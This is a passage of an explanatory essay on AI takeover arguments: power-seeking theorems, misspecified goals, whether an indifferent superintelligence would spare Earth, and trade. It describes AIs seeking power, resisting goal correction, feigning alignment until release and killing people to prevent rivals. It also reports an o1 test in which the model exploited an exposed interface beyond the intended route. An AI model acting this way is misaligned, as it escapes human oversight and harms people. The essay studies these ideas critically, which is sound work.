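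Thorstad's point about degree applies here too, since an agent could favour keeping its options open without disempowering humanity. An agent that prefers to be off can even "seek power", in the technical sense, by switching itself off.

Gaining power also doesn't always mean reducing someone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. He expects one agent's power to limit others' at least partly when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Turner and his co-authors say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

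### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks how much instrumental reasoning alone would tell us about her choices. He finds that she tends to leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the bias towards keeping present desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep them.

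Gallow calls an act convergent if Sia's chance of choosing it is better than 1/n, where n is the number of acts available to her. This is a low bar. With ten acts, an 11% chance would be enough, even though she would probably do something else. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

Part of his argument concerns agents that make only one decision. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. This shows little about whether agents seek resources, because an agent with no later decisions has no chance to use them. Series of decisions are a better test, and in those he does find the bias towards more choices, which matches the agent's preference for the right door. But he denies that having more choices is the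 same as surviving or owning more.

Tarsney is more willing to connect them. He argues that an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, and it also has other options. Similarly, free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney calls both arguments idealised, acknowledging that they assume an agent gives up nothing to survive or to get information.

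Much of the disagreement is therefore about what an agent must give up to gain resources. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money. An agent whose only goal was to bring someone milk as soon as possible would likewise fail if it stopped to gather resources. When people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with little sacrifice, Gallow objects that this assumes something about its desires, since what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants.

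This objection works for side effects that the agent might not mind, but it is less convincing for time, energy and materials. If a more capable agent can build the same power station with half the steel and in half the time, it has more steel and time left for other things, whatever its goal is.

A weak bias could also be serious if the stakes are high enough. Tarsney says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is "more than enough to worry about". He is more interested in how likely such an agent would be to try when its chances were poor and failure would hurt it badly. Calculating that requires assumptions about how likely it is to have different goals and what it would stand to lose.

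A different objection concerns the word "promote". Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reconstructs Bostrom's argument in three steps:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.
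3. Therefore, almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first step. For example, if you want to stay dry, you have a reason to put up your umbrella, unless it is full of holes. He argues that the second step needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two accounts he examines supports that step. One explains promotion in terms of probability, and the other in terms of how an act fits a goal.

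If Sharadin is right, Bostrom's informal argument has a gap. The theorems don't have this gap because they never use promotion. An optimal agent goes through the right door in 18 of the 24 cases however philosophers define promotion. But the theorems can't fill the gap, since they don't show that extreme amounts of resources would be worth acquiring for almost any goal.

Sharadin also notes that philosophers have used the same pattern of argument to reach hopeful conclusions. On a common reading, Kant argued that people with limited bodies and minds will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, so they all have reason to want a world where people help each other. This argument depends on those limits, so it would not apply to an agent that never needed help.

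### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney gives the most general treatment. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and can have any utility function over a finite set of final outcomes. He calls its goals random if the process that generates them favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of preferences and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. An agent has more power in one position than in another if the first lets it bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

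If one position offers every possibility that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other, and may accept some risk to reach it. If the extra possibilities extend the range in every direction, as those from more money or computing power might, the agent chooses that position with probability 1. Tarsney concedes that real choices are rarely this simple, because gaining some possibilities usually means losing others.

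In those cases there may be no fact about which position gives more power that would also predict what a random agent will choose. Tarsney's proof uses two positions, which work out as follows with four possible outcomes:

| What the agent can do | Value if it finds one outcome bad (0) and the rest good (1) | Value if it finds one outcome good (1) and the rest bad (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely | **1** | 1/3 |
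| Raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others | 5/6 | **1/2** |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to veto the one result it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please prefers to boost the one result it wants. We can't predict which position a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can avoid this problem, so it isn't limited to the four notions of power he defines.

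The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would rank any other position higher, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. Even these agents might not seek it if they expected to do very well without it or if trying would greatly set back their goals. The thesis predicts much less about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for total control and seeking power carries great risks.

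### Goals that come from training

Engineers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but he thinks it is fair to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

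Thorstad shows that a count can mislead when goals aren't random. In one example, an agent meets an old lady and can help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. As with the doors, the split is one to three, with one option that helps her and three that harm her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values among the four acts would favour harming her, but nobody would conclude that a moderately decent agent is likely to harm her.

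The count is more informative about what happens when designers fail. Suppose they want the agent to go left, and they succeed 90% of the time in making it prefer the room there. If its preferred room were random whenever they failed, the agent would go right in 7.5% of cases, which is three-quarters of the remaining 10%. With 999 rooms on the right instead of three, the figure would rise only to just under 10%. Adding rooms on the right makes almost every failure send the agent right, but it doesn't change how often designers fail.

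Even unsuccessful training would probably influence an agent's goals. A flawed attempt to train an agent to fetch milk, for example, would probably produce a goal related to milk or errands. Goals shaped by training could make an agent less interested in power than random goals would. They could also make it more interested, because companies have reason to build agents for long, open-ended work, such as running a business, where money and staying switched on are useful throughout. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, a built-in aversion to power is as likely as a built-in attraction to it. Training gives designers a chance to instil the aversion, but the theorems can't show whether they will succeed.

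Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a reward function shapes a network during training, but the trained system does not necessarily pursue that reward. To apply their theorem to such systems, they suggest that different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change what the person cares about. They label this as speculation. Experiments are needed to establish how trained agents actually behave.

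### How far the 2015 result generalises

The later theorems show that the preference for having more options does not depend on the separate regions of the 2015 model. They also relax the model's other assumptions, though no single theorem relaxes them all. Turner and Tadepalli do not require the agent to optimise, and Tarsney allows any utility function over final outcomes, including ones that make an agent want two regions to match.

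The part of the 2015 result that concerns humans doesn't generalise in the same way. Theorem 2 relies on a human region to which the agent is indifferent, and the later theorems contain no such region. An agent that prefers more options might get them from an asteroid, by trading, or by learning something new. Predicting that it would take them from people still requires showing that people have something it needs or can block something it wants, and that it would gain more than it lost by taking from them.

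The prediction is therefore strongest for an agent that judges its actions by their long-run outcomes, has goals that many different outcomes would affect, and could gain nearly complete control without giving up much. If the agent also wants things that people would try to prevent, some of its control would be taken from them. We can conclude much less from the theorems about an agent that has only one short task to finish, is averse to seizing control, or has rivals strong enough to stop it.

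## How much of human values must a goal capture?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main theorems mostly concern indifferent agents, but a trained agent's goal will probably include part of what people want. The case against such incomplete goals rests on competition for resources. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably at odds. An agent whose goal omits something people value can be at odds with them in the same way, because the resources that thing uses could go towards the agent's goal.

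### Why a short list is unlikely to be complete

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that nobody can sum up human values in a few lines. In one of his examples, recounted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), someone who wants to rescue their mother from a building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and a genie throws her out of it. Adding "alive" to the wish would not fix it, because the person also cares whether she is badly burned, and about much else that nobody would think to mention. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description of these values exists, but he doesn't expect it to be short. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* gives the technical version of the claim, that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. This means that even the shortest computer program that could reproduce them would be long.

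Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, concluded that people can get a good outcome from a superintelligence, but not with a simple design. He recommended that the AI learn human values in detail and inherit them. His pessimism about simpler designs also relies on the claim that losing one part of human values can ruin the result. In a passage reproduced in Issawiki's *One wrong number problem*, he compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which may not connect you to someone 90% similar to him. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value, though he calls listing such qualities "a fool's errand". In Grace's summary of his view, an agent without boredom might most prefer a future that repeats one otherwise perfect moment again and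 again.

Values could have many parts without being fragile in this way. Losing one article barely harms an encyclopaedia, while one wrong digit makes a phone number useless, even though it is much shorter. How fragile human values are depends largely on whether plenty of one good thing can make up for the lack of another.

### What happens to the part left out

Suppose people have three units of land to divide among farms (a), homes (b) and forest (c), and they value the result at ln a + ln b + ln c. The natural logarithm, ln, is 0 for one unit. It rises more and more slowly above that and falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. The best division is therefore one unit of each, for a total of 0. Now suppose an agent's goal mentions only farms and homes, so that it maximises ln a + ln b. Each piece of forest it clears makes room for a little more of both:

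| Forest | Farms and homes, each | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.495 | 0.80 | −3.80 |
| 0.001 | 1.4995 | 0.81 | −6.10 |

Between the last two rows, the agent gains less than 0.01 and people lose 2.3. An agent that maximises its goal exactly still takes the gain, because its goal does not include what people lose.

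The same agent could look helpful at first. If the land started as 2.5 units of forest and a quarter of a unit each of farms and homes, its true value would be −1.86. Clearing forest would benefit people until the three shares were equal. Even with a tenth of a unit of forest left, people would be better off than at the start. Soon afterwards they would be worse off than at the start, while the agent's score kept rising.

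### When an omission is costly without limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which this happens. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and it changes the world bit by bit until its score on that goal approaches the highest possible value.

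By the paper's first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's goal ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that its goal includes. This isn't necessarily bad for people, because the lowest level might be comfortable.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is bad. Choose any level of utility, however low. A robot that drives its score towards the maximum will eventually push people below that level if two conditions hold:

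- **Compactness.** For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- **A low floor.** At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts with the set of states that meet the chosen level of utility. This set is compact, so one state in it gives the robot its highest score within the set. From that state, the robot can lower the omitted attribute a little further and raise one that its goal mentions. Its score is then higher than any in the set, so the new state must lie outside the set, where people's utility is below the chosen level. This holds whichever attributes the goal includes, as long as it omits at least one, and whatever route the robot takes.

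Both conditions hold in the land example, but small changes would break them. If people valued the land at a + b + c, compactness would fail because an extra field would fully make up for a lost wood, and clearing the forest would leave them no worse off. If something kept the forest from shrinking below half a unit, the agent would stop at a true value of −0.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical assumptions, compactness holds when the extra value from increasing an attribute, per unit of resources used, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. That is plausible for many things people value, since no amount of housing makes up for having no food. But it is an assumption about human values, which the theorem doesn't prove.

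One illustration of the model is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the goal they give it includes only the first two. In the calculation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually drops below its starting point whichever pair of attributes the goal includes. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from data on a real platform, so they don't measure how much harm such systems do.

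The theorem describes where optimisation ends if it continues indefinitely with a fixed goal, but not how soon the harm begins or whether a real system would get that far. For this reason, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the work in a discussion of limiting how strongly an AI optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep gaining if they revise the goal as conditions change. This requires a robot that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. If Omohundro is right that agents have reason to protect their present goals, the last requirement may be hard to meet.

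### Whether small errors are catastrophic

Grace objects that leaving a value out altogether is a different kind of mistake from getting it slightly wrong. She writes that you could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But forgetting the nose is a mistake children make when drawing from memory, and AI systems that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never make it. Forgetting boredom is similarly a mistake people make when writing down human values from memory, and she suspects that writing them down seemed closer to the plan when Yudkowsky made his argument.

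The land example supports her up to a point. Suppose the agent does care about forest but gives it the wrong weight, so that it maximises ln a + ln b + w ln c. At half the proper weight (w = 0.5), it keeps 0.6 units of forest and the true value is −0.15. To people, that is about as bad as losing 5% of the land and dividing the rest equally. A tenth of the proper weight is as bad as losing about a third of the land, and a hundredth is as bad as losing about two-thirds. The loss is unlimited only when the weight is zero. Modest errors in weight therefore do little harm here, but a large error can do great damage even if the agent's goal omits nothing.

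Grace also argues that an AI doesn't have to match anyone's values exactly. People's values would probably still differ somewhat after as much reflection as they liked, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a region instead of a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, she sees no reason to expect the future it shaped to be worse than one shaped by some other human. She allows that this could still be a great loss to someone who values their own ideal future far more than anyone else's. Nobody knows how far outside the region an AI's values could safely fall, and she thinks those who predict catastrophe need an answer.

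Her comparison with faces has a weakness, because a face generator produces images that resemble its training examples, while a maximiser searches for whatever scores highest, which may resemble none of them. An agent's values could therefore match ours closely in familiar situations and still lead to disaster. Suppose it has learned to score the land at 1.01(a − 1) + (b − 1) + (c − 1). As long as each use of land stays within 10% of one unit, this score never differs from the true value by more than 0.02. But the agent gets its highest score, 0.02, by turning all three units into farms, which leaves people with no homes or forest.

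Human moral theories may have the same problem. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) includes a comic illustration in which different moralities all support giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. When they are taken to extremes, religious morality leads to everyone singing songs of praise in giant cubes made of semiprecious stones, while a morality of rules leads to everyone being a libertarian. Agreement about charity would therefore be poor evidence that two agents would build similar worlds if they had the power to.

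More varied training examples would help. An agent that had seen how people react to homelessness would probably not score homes on a straight line all the way down to zero, and Grace expects errors to shrink as the data grow. But there are no examples from worlds that nobody has lived in, so her argument is strongest for an agent that stays near familiar situations and weaker for one that is powerful enough to remake the world and inclined to maximize its score.

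### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

Long before today's AI systems, Bill Hibbard proposed that a superintelligence could learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. According to *Magical Categories*, Hibbard indignantly answered that such an advanced machine would recognise expressions more accurately than people do and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a smile.

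Barnett makes a related point with better evidence, drawn from GPT-4, a language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text) made by OpenAI. GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett concludes that specifying human values is easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested, because people can now ask a model openly whether an outcome is good or bad and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. In principle, engineers could use those answers as the goal of another system instead of writing a list of values from memory. Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI's researchers expected AI systems to be ignorant of human values.

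MIRI's researchers reply that the harder problem is getting an AI to pursue those values. Soares puts "the lion's share" of the difficulty in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and much less in deciding what to point it at. A MIRI research agenda from 2017 makes a comparison with evolution. People may understand that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but learning this doesn't make them find contraceptives abhorrent. An AI could likewise predict exactly what its designers would disapprove of but use that knowledge only for planning, perhaps to avoid being stopped.

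Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares about human values. But he disputes the history, arguing that MIRI had presented both steps as hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares used a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares blamed the goal Mickey gave the broom, which left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett doesn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like that one.

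Barnett's evidence weakens the argument from complexity because it shows that nobody has to write out human values by hand. But a function that judges everyday cases as well as an average person could still fail in the extreme cases that a maximiser would seek out. Good answers are also only evidence of what a model knows, and don't tell us what it would do when its own goal conflicts with people's wishes.

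A model's choices are better evidence of its values than its stated opinions, but Grace points out that even good behaviour could be misleading. Training might accidentally produce a system that has some other goal, understands its situation, and acts as its trainers want until they release it. Its values could be almost anything, and more examples of human preferences would not necessarily bring them closer to ours. If engineers can avoid creating such a system, Grace thinks it plausible that the remaining gap between an AI's values and ours would be very small.

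## Why would an agent not leave humans alone?

An agent with values far from ours might still do us no harm if it wanted nothing we have. Tipler expects this of AIs because humans are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, whereas AIs would be well suited to space. He thinks they will "leave the Earth, and never look back", much as most of our ancestors left the East African Rift Valley. He expects them to settle the Moon and Mars, or perhaps take them apart, and then spread through the universe.

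Many people worry about what will happen once AI no longer needs human workers. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, credits Matthew Barnett with the hopeful reply that such an AI would also have less reason to harm people. For example, a machine with its own robots has no use for forced labour. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, claims that under suitable laws the vast majority of unaligned agents would have "no compelling instrumental reason to harm humans". His main example is a paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability, which would get more paperclips by buying them than by stealing and risking shutdown.

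Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent might find far more energy in space than on Earth, and that its computers might be easier to cool there. They reply that the agent can take those resources and Earth's as well, so it would still have reason to strip the Earth if doing so yielded more resources than it used.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares people to chimpanzees. Humans have plenty of space outside the chimpanzees' forests, but they clear the forests anyway because they want the land and wood. Tipler's example of the Rift Valley fits this pattern better than it fits his own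 argument, because people spread over the whole world without giving up the valley, where millions still live and farm. He also accepts that AIs might dismantle other planets, but doesn't explain why they would spare Earth.

### What Earth has to offer

Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per day, and that the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. The stored energy equals about ten days of sunlight. They also point out that humans already draw a surplus from the land easily.

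An agent can burn a forest only once, though. Over ten years, the same square metre receives about 3.65 × 10¹⁰ joules of sunlight, 365 times the energy stored in its living matter. An agent that planned to stay would gain much more by covering the land with solar panels than by burning the biosphere, but people would lose their farmland in either case.

Both amounts are tiny compared with the Sun's output. At Earth's distance d, sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and the Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore:

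πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is less than half a billionth. The living matter is worth even less on this scale. Everything growing on the Earth's roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in about 40 millionths of a second.

The value of Earth's energy to an agent therefore depends on how much energy the agent can already collect elsewhere. Earth's energy is negligible to an agent that has surrounded the Sun with collectors, but it is nearly all the energy within reach of an agent that runs in a few data centres and has no spacecraft. Tipler describes the first situation, but an AI would start out in the second. The mines, factories and power stations it could use to build a space industry are all on Earth.

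Matter is also less abundant beyond Earth than energy is. Earth has only about 0.2% of the planets' total mass, but most of the rest is in gas giants. Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the whole asteroid belt has roughly 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. Asteroids would still be the easier source of material at first for building in space, because lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 6 × 10⁷ joules, about the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in six days. An agent with a limited project might never need more than the asteroids, but one that wanted as much rock and metal as possible would eventually have a reason to return to Earth.

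### A small cost is still a cost

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that the size of the solar system is not enough reason to expect AI to spare the Earth. If a superintelligence built a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors around the Sun that captures its light, leaving a hole for the Earth's sunlight would lose it 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to pay, but he wouldn't necessarily do it. An agent that gains nothing from the hole is slightly worse off for leaving it, and by Theorem 2 an exact maximiser would not accept even a slight loss.

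An agent that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive would need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food would take much more, since plants store only a small part of the light they receive, but that doesn't change his point. The agent's wish to keep people alive would protect them, and the size of the solar system would add little protection.

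In comparing a powerful mind to Arnault, Yudkowsky doesn't deny that rich people give money away. He claims only that such a mind won't spend even a small part of its wealth on a goal that doesn't interest it. He adds that if Arnault gave $77 to things at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

A better objection is that people already have the sunlight, so they aren't asking for a gift. A closer comparison would be Arnault taking $77 from a stranger's bank account, which he presumably wouldn't do. But his reasons would include the law, his reputation and his conscience. An agent that was indifferent to people and that nobody could stop would lack at least the legal reason and the moral one. The objection shows that a gift is a poor comparison, but it doesn't give such an agent a reason to leave people their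 sunlight.

Arnault might also leave the $77 alone because taking it wasn't worth his time. An AI could have a similar reason, since taking something can use more resources than it yields. But this probably doesn't apply to sunlight. The collectors between the Sun and the Earth would gather as much light as the others and take about as many resources to build, so if the rest of the shell was worth building, that part would be too. Leaving a hole might even take extra work, because the hole would have to follow the Earth around its orbit.

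Real machines are not exact maximisers, though, and half a billionth of an agent's energy income is probably far smaller than the errors in its forecasts. An imprecise planner might leave the hole or close it for an incidental reason, such as which design was easier to copy. Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system gives an agent no reason to leave the hole, but the less it would gain by closing the hole, the weaker a reason it would need to leave it open.

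In reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked him to quantify the extra resources an AI could get by killing people. Christiano thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance closer to 50% than 99%. Soares answered that he was explaining only what a completely indifferent AI would do. Their disagreement is mostly about whether a real AI would have some small reason to spare people, such as slight concern for them.

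### Harm as a side effect

An agent could also destroy things people need to survive, even if it didn't want those things itself. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In his 2023 essay, he gives the example of an AI that has no interest in burning the biosphere but encloses the Sun, causing the Earth to freeze.

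The Earth might stay warm even with a shell around the sun. The shell can't absorb energy forever without getting hotter, so it has to give off most of what it collects as infrared radiation. If it were inside Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would still receive about as much energy as it does now. But plants can't live on infrared, so harvests would fail.

A hole in such a shell would not be enough to save the Earth either. The planet would receive its usual sunlight plus a similar amount of infrared from the rest of the shell. A planet's temperature rises with roughly the fourth root of the energy it absorbs, so doubling that energy would warm the Earth by around 50 °C. To keep the planet livable, the agent would also have to plan to direct its waste heat elsewhere, though this might still take few of its resources.

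Heat could become a problem much earlier, while the AI's industry was still on Earth. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Energy use would have to double between nine and ten times from today's level for an AI's fusion plants to release a tenth as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun. At that point, the same fourth-root rule gives a warming of about 6 °C, not counting melting ice or other effects that could add to it, and machines could tolerate much more warming than crops can.

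An agent indifferent to humans would avoid harming them only if doing so served some other purpose. A highly capable agent could avoid the harm by moving its industry into space early, where it wouldn't have to deal with rain, rust or the planet's overheating, but it might be in a hurry. Soares points out that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an agent that wants as many galaxies as possible loses some by starting later.

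How much an agent would gain from haste depends on what is delaying it. If it were already collecting all the sunlight that falls on land, burning everything that grows there would give it at most about ten extra days' worth of energy, which is very little for an expansion lasting millions or billions of years. But keeping the Earth cool enough for farming could delay that expansion by years if the agent had to build most of its first factories here. Sparing people during its early growth would then set the agent back more than the Earth's share of sunlight suggests. The setback would be much smaller if the agent could start building in space quickly.

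### Humans as makers of rivals

Soares gives another reason an AI might attack people, which doesn't depend on the value of their land or sunlight. A civilisation that has just built one superintelligence might build another, and the second might threaten the first even if people themselves didn't. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching over them, because clever people would keep trying to evade the monitoring.

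This motive could affect even an agent that wanted very little. An agent that needed only one small asteroid to fully achieve its goal would have no use for the Earth, but it could still lose the asteroid to a rival. Barnett argues that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them, but this holds only if the AI has nothing to fear from what people might build.

But the agent could stop people from building a rival without killing them. Suppose it values what it has at 100 and sees a 1% chance that people, if left free, would build a rival that took everything. Its expected loss is then 1. It might lose 0.1 by dismantling the chip factories and guarding against new ones, which would reduce the chance to 0.01% and bring its total expected loss to 0.11. Suppose also that killing everyone would remove the danger entirely. The agent would then do better to kill them only if it lost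 less than 0.11 in the fighting and damage. These numbers are invented, but the argument depends on a comparison like this, and Soares gives only his judgement that killing would be easier.

An AI that took away people's chip factories but let them live would not be leaving them alone, since it would have taken something they value and would have to keep them from rebuilding it. They might still live long, comfortable lives. The motive to prevent rivals is therefore a much better reason to expect that an AI would interfere with people than to expect that everyone would die.

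It is also unclear how long people would remain a threat. A superintelligence with a few years' lead and most of the world's computers could presumably build better successors than people could. Other AIs, including altered copies of itself, might be a greater threat to it. People would be most dangerous to the first superintelligence soon after it appeared, when its lead was small. But at that stage it would also be most likely to depend on human power stations and repair crews, and a failed attack would do it the most harm.

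### When leaving people alone would be the better choice

An agent might leave people alone because it already had enough. If its utility stopped rising once it had a certain amount of energy, and it could get that amount from a few asteroids, Earth's resources would not increase its utility and Theorem 2 would not apply. Mohseni calls goals of this kind satiable, and accepts that an AI with such a goal could leave people as well off as before if it could get what it wanted without taking anything they have. He argues that an AI with an insatiable goal would take from people even without a war, for example by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. People could then be unable to afford food because machines had legally bought the farmland.

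Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for AIs that want little. If an OpenAI system escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would call that a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more persistent. His example is a 2024 test in which OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a practice computer and retrieve a piece of text. When a fault in the test kept the computer from starting, the model scanned the network, found an exposed control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the computer with a command that printed the text.

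The test is good evidence that the model is persistent, but not that it would seek resources without limit. The task had a clear end, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model went on collecting computers once it had the text. A company can want an AI that tries very hard to fix a power station without wanting one that tries to build as many power stations as possible. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for open-ended work, like curing ageing or running a business, where doing more nearly always brings a little more benefit.

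He gives two further reasons to doubt that an AI would be content with little. First, an agent with modest aims might build a more ambitious one to serve it, much as even a very lazy person might want a tireless genie. Second, training might produce an agent with a hundred different wants, and a single insatiable one would give it a use for more energy. If each want independently had a 95% chance of being satiable, the chance that all hundred were would be only about 0.6%. The true figure could be much higher, since the same training would shape all the wants and they would probably not be independent. Even so, if one want were insatiable, it would determine what the agent did with everything left over after satisfying the others.

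Mohseni adds that even a satiable AI might not leave people with everything they value. Satisfying people who want only food, housing and other things to consume would take few resources, and he agrees with Barnett that an AI with a bounded goal would have little reason to harm them. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to accept the risk that they will change its goal, which could set that goal back far more than feeding them would.

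An agent with an insatiable goal would also do better to leave people alone if it would lose more than it gained by taking what they have. In Mohseni's model, an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them can prefer an arrangement that leaves them as well off as they were before AI only if the share of its possible output that they could otherwise destroy is larger than the share of resources they need. If people needed a billionth of the AI's resources and could destroy a millionth of its output, they could have enough leverage. Expanding into space could therefore help people by making their needs a very small share of the available resources. But growth would shrink any fixed amount of damage they could do in the same proportion. If the AI's output grew a thousandfold, sabotage that would have destroyed a millionth of it would destroy only a billionth.

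Finally, the agent may be unable to take what it wants. Barnett expects the first AIs with goals of their own to be too weak to take over the world, so their human controllers could still modify them or shut them down. Some critics of the 2025 book also doubt that AI would have the necessary power, or such goals at all. A review in Lawfare, an outlet that covers law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven and says it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. None of these questions is about what an indifferent and unstoppable agent would do.

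*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* finds the book worrying but unconvincing, and argues that tech companies are unlikely to kill everyone because there is no profit in it. This gives companies a strong reason not to knowingly build a machine that would kill everyone, but it would not restrain a machine they had built by mistake and could no longer switch off.

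## Would a powerful agent trade with humans?

An agent that wants something people have could buy it instead of taking it. The main reason to expect this is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Hall thought this principle would lead powerful AI systems to behave ethically, and others use it to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs no matter how good AI becomes.

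### How both sides can gain

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with two goods. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make a hamburger and the same amount to make a cat video. An AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person can get two hamburgers by making them, or by making one video and swapping it with the AI:

| | Without trade | With trade |
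|---|---|---|
| Energy the person uses to get two hamburgers | 20,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| Energy the AI uses to get one cat video | 20 joules | 10 joules |

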